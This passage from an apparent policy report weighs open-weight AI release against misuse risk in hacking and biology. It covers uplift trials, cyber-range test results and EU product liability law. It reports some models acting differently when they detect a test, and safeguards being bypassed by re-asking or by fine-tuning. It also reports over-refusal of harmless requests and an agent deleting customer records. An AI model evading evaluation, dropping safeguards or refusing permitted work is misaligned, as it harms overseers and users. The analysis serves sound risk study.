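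Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the break-in supports them on one point, which is that safeguards meant to stop criminals can also keep victims from getting help. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that leading American models had refused to help the company because of their safeguards.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes the most detailed case that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Skilled teams can already get into almost any organization by traditional means, so AI adds less for them than for defenders. Saxe also notes that for several years attackers had AI that could help them deceive people, but it did not transform how they work.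 In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg extends the argument to AI that exceeds human ability. He argues that almost nothing would be safe if only one person had such an AI for hacking, but that if everyone had one, people would use it to strengthen every system.

Critics reply that defenders have the harder task. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard against all of them. An attacker can also use an unreliable tool and run it again when it fails, but a hospital that did this on its own network might shut down its wards. Bengio and colleagues add that critical services find AI tools hard to adopt because the tools lack standard quality checks. Live contests between AI agents offer some evidence against an attacker's advantage, since *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between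 attack and defense when defenders had to keep their services running. However, both sides in such a contest work under the same constraints, unlike a hospital and a ransomware gang.

In *Balance of terror* (Open Forum, 2026), David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that giving everyone powerful AI systems would produce a stable balance. Even if it did, he writes, the world might first have to go through a period of great damage. This is a good reply to Zuckerberg, who gives reasons to expect better security eventually but says less about the months before everyone's systems have been repaired. Zuckerberg does propose that AI companies help the government protect critical infrastructure early.

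Some of this disagreement comes from treating attackers as one group. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated attackers from opportunists, who act only when it is easy. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. Under these assumptions, one year after a developer withholds a model, these attackers have a 61% chance of having an equivalent and the defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate release would have raised both to 100%, a larger increase for the defenders.

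Opportunists, who would attack only if a free model did most of the work, may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Saxe's argument is therefore weakest for them and strongest for state hackers and large criminal groups. The net effect of release then depends on how many opportunists there are, how much harm they do and how quickly defenders use their access to build working protection. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

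In October 2026, so many serious software flaws came to light that people called the month "Black October", an early example of what happens as these abilities spread. Security teams were strained, but they were fixing the flaws. A few weeks earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who defends open weights, had written that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been openly released in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by this but admits to being nervous and thinks "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive period of repair. He also stresses that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used an open-weight model to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser, but a real attacker would still have had to get people to visit.

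### Why biology may be different

Amodei answered the industry letter within days in a reply that Anthropic published. He agrees with much of the letter and opposes a ban on open weights, but rejects the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and gives biology as his example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defense would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American program that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

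A software company can send a patch to every customer within hours, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time, while the disease spreads by itself. If everyone had the same excellent model, defenders might design the vaccine in a day and still need months to protect the population. Amodei's example does not show that attackers would gain more in every field. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them.

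Fake intimate images are a different case. A better detector can prove that an image is fake, but Bengio and colleagues note that some images do harm even when everyone knows they are fake. Giving the victim access to the same model does not help much either.

Zuckerberg also treats biology separately and calls for "additional humility" because history offers little guidance. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. Wroe argues that if the balance-of-power strategy needs an exception for the most dangerous use, it cannot be very reliable for hacking either. That does not follow, because defenders can patch software far faster than they can vaccinate a country. But the exception does weaken any general claim that wide access makes people safer.

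For biology, Zuckerberg wants governments to focus on the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier to control than knowledge. American law does not currently require companies that make custom DNA to check what their customers are buying. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 such companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

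## What tests of biology and cyber uplift have found

Researchers measure uplift in two main ways. For a benchmark, they give a model a fixed set of problems and compare its score with the scores of other models or human experts. For an uplift trial, they let some people use a model and give others only the internet, then see how much better the first group does. A trial comes closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it takes months, and by the time the results come out, developers have often released better models.

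Nearly all the human trials in biology used closed models. The biological evidence on open-weight models comes mostly from benchmarks, so anyone estimating their uplift has to assume they would help people about as much as closed models with similar scores. In cyber, evaluators have run the same simulated attacks with both kinds of model, which makes the comparison more direct.

### Early biology trials

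The first trials found no clear uplift. In a study published in January 2024, RAND, an American policy research institute, had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the web and others with the web alone. RAND did not name the models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gives the result as p = 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap between the two groups at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time.

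OpenAI published its own trial of 100participants the same month, half of them biologists with doctorates. Access to GPT-4, a closed model, improved participants' answers slightly, but the gains were not statistically significant. In 2024, Anthropic also found no significant uplift from its closed model Claude 3 among 30 experts, although some of them used a version without the usual training to refuse.

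These models are now several generations old, and the trials were small. With 15 teams, ordinary variation between teams could hide even a fairly large uplift.

Written exercises in 2025 showed larger effects. In an Anthropic trial, people using the closed Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and those using the closed Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that other companies also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices. But when Anthropic had eight people do laboratory work in 2025, it found no evidence that Claude helped them.

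AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes another large effect on written work. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. An odds ratio sounds larger than the corresponding change in probability. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded (an invented figure), this ratio would mean that about 54% of the model users did. That would still be a big improvement, but the participants only had to write the protocol.

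### Computer tasks and laboratory work

Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, one on computer tasks and one in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use a range of models, mainly closed ones such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the task sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with models outscored them on three. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

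The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices evidently ignored or failed to draw out some of the models' best answers, so a more practiced user might gain more than this study measured.

The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is the largest public randomized trial of its kind. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half of them could use the internet and closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other half had only the internet.

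Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). The difference is not significant, and too few people finished for the trial to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times it.

Hong and colleagues then looked for smaller signs of help. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because they added the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the people using models thought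 less of them at the end than in the second week.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that some had failed because they used the wrong materials or methods. Many readers had taken the trial as evidence for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them, about 21%, completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, and a few had used the wrong method. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%. The lower figure had made poor hand skills look like the main obstacle.

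The models had often given bad advice about a choice that needed no laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift. But 17 of the 29 people who had made workable choices still failed, so better advice would not have removed every obstacle.

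Researchers disagree about how much protection the remaining obstacles give. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on inexperience to stop people. Machines can also replace some of the handwork. In a test described in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a closed OpenAI model, o4-mini, wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully. The leading models matched or exceeded human experts on the rest of that benchmark, which combines biology with software. An attacker would need access to such a robot, and a company that rents one out could check its customers.

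### gpt-oss and later open-weight models

OpenAI ran the most thorough published tests of an open-weight model's biological abilities before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Other people would be able to fine-tune the model, so OpenAI's researchers did so first, as a well-equipped attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For cyber, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

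Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released about four months earlier. In both biology and cyber, gpt-oss also stayed below "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological capabilities available in open-weight models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

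On some tests, the gap with the closed model was very small. Zhang notes in his taxonomy of attackers that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. So gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, partly because the existing open-weight models were quite good.

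Open-weight models have improved since then. The safety organization SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and found it a few months behind the closed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology or offensive cyber tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

Some developers of open-weight models train them to refuse harmful requests. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but it complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones. The refusals may stop some casual misuse until somebody removes them by fine-tuning the model.

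### AISI's measurement of the cyber lag

AISI's July 2026 study, the source of the four-to-seven-month lag, used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. A technically minded person with little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight usually need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months before it.

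The second test was a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack alone. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model released just under seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an even older closed model that had never been the leading model.

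The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based the four-month lag on the narrow tasks and the seven-month lag on the cyber range. In its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. The step count also does not show whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

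The open-weight models were cheaper too. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help against a target where each run has some small chance of success, but not if the model cannot get past one of the steps.

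Safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI (2026) reports the results on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward exploiting them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

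| | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the best closed models. It completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own once given a way in. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

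The security company Irregular reached a similar view from separate tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model was much more reliable on long attacks than earlier open-weight models and could recover from failed approaches, but had no verified success on the hardest set of problems.

The gap in hacking was wider than Kimi K3's general abilities would suggest. The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, as White House adviser Michael Kratsios had alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain little about hacking. The scores fit this explanation but do not establish that the distillation happened. If the explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model may also slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities to open-weight models.

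The size of the lag also depends on the test. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier open-weight model, included scores for gpt-oss and the closed Claude Opus 4. On one hacking benchmark, gpt-oss scored 49.5 and Opus 4 scored 46.9. On another, gpt-oss scored 42.2 and Opus 4 scored 66.7. Depending on which benchmark they cited, a person could argue that open-weight models had caught up or that they were far behind.

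Estimates that combine many tests are therefore more useful, and they roughly agree. In autumn 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber ability from the research organization Epoch AI and estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

In its newest comparison, published on December 8, AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro against Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Mythos 5 dates from June, while Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that open-weight models' lag behind closed ones has broadly held since July, while the abilities available to everyone have grown.

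The first of the new ranges imitates a small company that has followed basic security advice. Its defenses include live antivirus software on every machine and a ban on weaker ways of logging in (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to rank them. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 fell just short. Neither model could break into the hardest range, Zero Energy. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

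AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it, which refused no requests. This is a fair comparison of the two models' abilities, but not of how much help a criminal would get from each, since Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos and tries to block dangerous requests. A closed model can be months ahead in ability and still be less useful to an attacker than the best open-weight model.

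### Misuse and defense outside the tests

Published cases of misuse involve closed models more often than open-weight ones. Booz Allen lists three major incidents for the year to August 2026. Two involved closed models: the break-in at Hugging Face, and a spying campaign reported by Anthropic in which Anthropic's own model carried out most of the operation. Booz Allen names no model for the third incident, the attacks on an Asian country's government.

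Attackers have used open-weight models too. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LAMEHUG, which used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write the commands it ran on infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The malware reached the model through a hosted service, so the hackers didn't have the protection of running a private copy.

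The small number of known cases is poor evidence that open-weight models are rarely misused. Much of what the public knows about AI in cyberattacks comes from AI companies that studied their own users' activity, and nobody can do that for a privately run copy of an open-weight model. An investigator who finds malicious code on a victim's computer usually cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did. Known cases would therefore skew toward closed models even if attackers preferred open-weight ones.

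There is also little documented defensive use. The best-known case is Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 attack, which The Decoder reports the company fended off with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one such attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that claim overstated. Hugging Face is an AI company whose staff know how to run a large model at short notice. Most victims would need someone else to do this for them, so this one success is weak evidence of how they would fare.

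One of the closed models that refused to help Hugging Face could have served it just as well if the developer could have quickly confirmed that the request came from the victim of an attack. Until developers offer such a check, open-weight models fill a need.

### What the tests leave out

Simulated networks are easier to attack than well-run real ones. No human defender watches the AISI ranges, and on The Last Ones a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain, and the designers planted a route for it to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. Two closed OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), but nobody was on duty who might have noticed them and cut the connection.

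How much this matters depends on the victim. A bank has people watching its network day and night, but a small clinic with old software may have no security staff, which makes The Last Ones a realistic test of an attack on the clinic.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. Elicitation is the evaluators' term for getting the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it better tools or more time. In late 2024, AISI found that the best outside software built around a model raised its success rate on programming tasks by almost 40% compared with a minimal setup. AISI says its July cyber study probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune the setup for them. It also did not fine-tune them for hacking, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Attackers can keep trying to improve a model for years after its weights are public, so its score on release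 day is closer to a minimum than a final measurement.

Biology benchmarks leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard. Experiments fail for unclear reasons and produce blurry images and conflicting readings. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that earlier benchmarks may miss these difficulties because they use charts and images chosen for scientific papers. OpenAI's new benchmark has 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. These tasks are more realistic, but even when a model correctly interprets a photograph of a failed experiment, the person repeating it may lack the manual skill to do it properly.

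Some models behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio and colleagues say that this has become more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the skills to do so, but a failure may be due to the setup. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help a moderately well-funded state program build weapons of mass destruction. An open-weight developer faces the same uncertainty and cannot withdraw a released model if the tests missed something.

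### How long defenders have to prepare

Defenders can use the capability lag to estimate how long they have before open-weight models match closed ones. Two closed models had solved Zero Energy by December 1, 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model might match them between about April and July 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecasts that open-weight models will probably match today's frontier closed models during 2027.

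These dates are rough, and AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps that closed models had made that spring. A partial answer came the same month, when Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, a closed model, had been the first to complete it about three months earlier, in April, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

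Attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model with these capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5, another closed model, had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, weeks into the head start that Anthropic had tried to give defenders. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, but AISI has found ways around those of every system it has tested.

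A six-month lag also gives some defenders less than six months to work. In an invented example, a hospital hears about a new threat after one month, takes three months to fund the repairs and needs four more to replace its old systems without closing wards. It finishes two months after the open-weight model arrives. The hospital would gain more from an earlier warning or money already set aside than from a slightly longer lag.

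AISI's figures apply only to cyber, and nobody has measured the lag in biology as carefully. gpt-oss nearly tied o3 on troubleshooting about four months after o3's release, which suggests that the lag in biology may not be much longer than in cyber, at least on written tests. A lag of that length would be far too short to develop a vaccine and give it to a whole population.

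## Comparison with consumer products, cars, chemicals and pathogens

Governments regulate lawnmowers, cars, medicines, guns, chemicals and pathogens in different ways, and both sides of the debate about open weights draw on these laws when they argue about AI. Nearly all of the laws concern physical objects, so a legislator who wants to reuse one has to know which parts would still work when applied to a file of model weights.

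### Unreasonable risk

The US Congress passed the *Consumer Product Safety Act* in 1972 to protect the public from "unreasonable risks of injury", and created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to carry it out. The Act does not define the phrase. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission* draws on the legislative history to describe a test that weighs a product's performance and availability against how often and how badly it injures people. Foreseeable abuse also counts, so a manufacturer is not excused just because the customer ignored the instructions.

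In the 1970s, for example, the blades of walk-behind power mowers injured about 77,000 Americans a year, according to the court's opinion in *Southland Mower Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. An estimated 9,900 of these injuries involved losing at least one finger or toe. The injuries cost about $253 million a year, or roughly $3,300 each, not counting pain. The CPSC responded with design rules, which according to Justia include a test with a foot-shaped probe and a control that stops the blade within three seconds. Because mowers could be made safer and still cut grass, the CPSC did not need to ban them or license their users.

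Congress limited the CPSC's powers. By statute, any standard must be "reasonably necessary" to reduce an unreasonable risk, and the CPSC must rely on a voluntary industry standard if that would reduce the risk enough. Under *15 U.S.C. § 2057*, the CPSC can ban a product only if no feasible standard would adequately protect the public. To force a recall, it must show that a defect creates a substantial risk of injury, for example because the manufacturer sold so many defective units. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which wants narrower powers for regulators, complains that the Act does not define "product defect".

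The Act also excludes tobacco, cars, pesticides, guns and ammunition, aircraft, boats, medicines, cosmetics and food. Other federal agencies generally regulate these goods, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains. Congress also forbade the CPSC to restrict the manufacture or sale of guns. America's general product safety law therefore excludes several of the goods that people most often compare with AI.

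The mower standard rested on a count of injuries. A regulator could count people hurt by a chatbot's medical advice in much the same way. Biological attacks with a model's help have so far only been forecast, so the regulator would have to estimate their likelihood from uplift trials and benchmarks instead of hospital records.

### Safety and liability in the European Union

Since December 2024, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 on general product safety* (2023) has required businesses to supply consumers only with safe products. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risk compatible with its use. The manufacturer must analyze the risks before sale, keep the technical documents for ten years, and put its name and address on the product or packaging. A manufacturer that learns its product is dangerous must correct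 the problem, warn consumers and inform the authorities.

The regulation covers software as well as objects. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) mention chatbots and count harm to mental health, so an app whose design causes anxiety or poor sleep could be unsafe. But the regulation protects the product's consumers, so it is poorly suited to a model that is safe for its user but could help that user attack a hospital.

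A separate law, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853), determines who pays after an injury. It replaces rules from 1985. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. This matters for AI because few victims could explain how a model works internally.

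Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The directive's examples of such misuse are a machine operator losing concentration and the behavior of children. Elsewhere it describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which seems to exclude crime.

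Suppose a hacker exploits a security flaw in an internet-connected heater and burns down a house. If the heater was defective because the flaw made it less safe than its owner could expect, its manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the hacker. Now suppose the hacker found the flaw with an AI model, which competently did what the hacker asked. To recover money from the model's developer, the homeowner would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect a model to refuse such requests.

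Even a successful claim would leave much of the damage from a cyberattack uncompensated. Under the directive, people can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses or for property or data used for professional purposes. A hospital could not claim for computers wrecked by an attack, though a patient it injured could.

### Software and the open-source exception

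The new directive lists software in its definition of a product, which settles an earlier dispute among lawyers. Its preamble names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. Software is covered whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book or source code by itself, though it does cover a digital design that drives a 3D printer. A bare file of weights is hard to classify from these examples, because it does nothing alone but needs only standard software to run.

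The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The exemption most clearly covers a hobbyist who posts a model for free. If a manufacturer then builds the hobbyist's software into a product it sells, the manufacturer, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in that software.

Many open-weight models may not qualify, because the liability directive's preamble describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that users can freely use, modify and redistribute. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) pointed out in *Open-Access AI* that Meta's license for Llama 3.2 prohibited a list of uses and excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Even a permissive license leaves some doubt, because the directive mentions only source code, whereas a definition for AI models in a comparison by Interoperable Europe, an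 EU site, expressly mentions public weights.

The supply must also be non-commercial, and software supplied free of charge can still be commercial, for instance if users provide personal data in exchange. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exception, and Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission's guidance treats paid enterprise editions and services that make money through the software as commercial. If courts reason the same way about liability, a company like Moonshot, which publishes weights and sells access to a hosted copy, would probably fall outside the directive's exception.

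The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. A correction moved the start date one day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An injured person generally cannot use a directive against a company until the national parliament has passed a matching law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had done so, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In late November, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) still listed Austria and Bulgaria as having only drafts. According to the tracker, the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in early 2025, which leaves this directive as its main no-fault law for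 harm from AI.

### A seller, a defect and a recall

Product law works well for a faulty kettle because the buyer can identify the manufacturer, the danger comes from a defect rather than criminal misuse, and the manufacturer can recall the kettle. Hosted models and published weights meet these conditions to very different degrees.

A company that hosts a model is identifiable and has customers and assets. If it is based outside the EU, an injured person may be able to pursue its importer or authorized representative instead. Published weights usually start with an identifiable developer too, such as OpenAI or Moonshot, but responsibility is harder to assign once other people modify them. Under the product safety regulation, a person who substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's duties. This rule works for a company that fine-tunes a model and sells the result. But consumers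 who modify a product for their own use are exempt, and someone who removes a model's refusals and posts it anonymously for free may not be engaged in commerce. inno3's *Open Source and AI* describes a similar tension across open-source software, where the "manufacturer" is often a scattered group of volunteers.

The regulation counts a modification as substantial only if the original risk assessment did not foresee it, which has another odd consequence for model weights. Every competent developer of open-weight models foresees that people will remove the refusals, and OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss itself to test the effects. On a literal reading, a careful developer could remain the only manufacturer of a version without refusals, while a developer that never considered the possibility could argue that whoever modified the model had taken over its duties. Courts would presumably resist rewarding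 ignorance, but legislators plainly did not write this rule with weights in mind.

If a chatbot tells a child to take a dangerous dose of medicine, the product is defective whether the family downloaded it or used a website. Hacking ability is harder to treat as a defect, because security teams want the same ability that criminals do. The developer cannot remove it and keep the product useful to those teams, whereas the mower manufacturers could add a blade control and still have a useful mower. A court might treat a hosted service's failure to check its customers or ban attackers as the defect, but a developer of published weights has no customer accounts to check.

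The regulation defines a recall as an effort to get the product returned. The developer of a hosted model can change it without getting anything back from users. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for everyone using its service. A toaster manufacturer cannot do this, and its recalls always miss some owners, but the missed toasters wear out and do not multiply. A developer that has published a model's weights can carry out what the regulation calls a withdrawal, which stops further supply, but only from its own download page. It cannot carry out a recall, because sending a file back does not remove the user's copy.

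The liability directive partly adjusts for this. A manufacturer that can still supply updates generally remains liable for defects that appear after the sale, including a missing security update. This clearly covers a developer that hosts its model. A developer that publishes its weights can post a corrected version but cannot install it on users' machines, and the directive makes an exception where installation is beyond the manufacturer's control. Publishing may therefore reduce the developer's future liability, even though it makes the product harder to fix.

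### Cars, drivers and the principle of control

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web-publishing project Drupal, defends a version of this result in *Responsibility follows control*. He argues that responsibility for a harm should fall on those who controlled the choices that made it possible. One company makes most of these choices for a hosted model, but several parties share them when the weights are published. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A site such as Hugging Face controls which files it scans and what it tells users about where a model came from. A company that builds a product with the model decides what data and tools the model can access. Users decide whether to deliberately misuse it.

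Buytaert compares regulating AI to regulating cars. The government sets safety standards, manufacturers certify that their cars meet them, and drivers must pass a test. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if that customer then causes a crash. Each rule applies to whoever can still prevent the harm at that point. He would divide responsibility for AI in the same way, with testing duties for developers, checks on origin and file integrity for distributors, and rules on permissions for companies that build products.

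This fits accidents with AI agents rather well. Suppose a company connects a model to its customer records and the model deletes them. The model wrote the command, but somebody at the company allowed it to run without a person's approval or a backup. The company could have prevented the loss whether it used an open-weight model or a closed one, and a rule about the weights would not have addressed that mistake.

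The comparison is weaker for deliberate attacks, because a driving test can show whether people know how to steer but not whether they will drive into a crowd. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, argues against holding AI developers responsible for other people's uses of their models, which she thinks would discourage them from sharing models. She notes that the law does not hold a car manufacturer responsible for a customer who drives a bomb into a marketplace. She is right about cars, but the car, like the motor in Ng's guided bomb, is a minor part of the weapon, and people who sell bomb ingredients do have legal duties to watch for buyers who may be making bombs.

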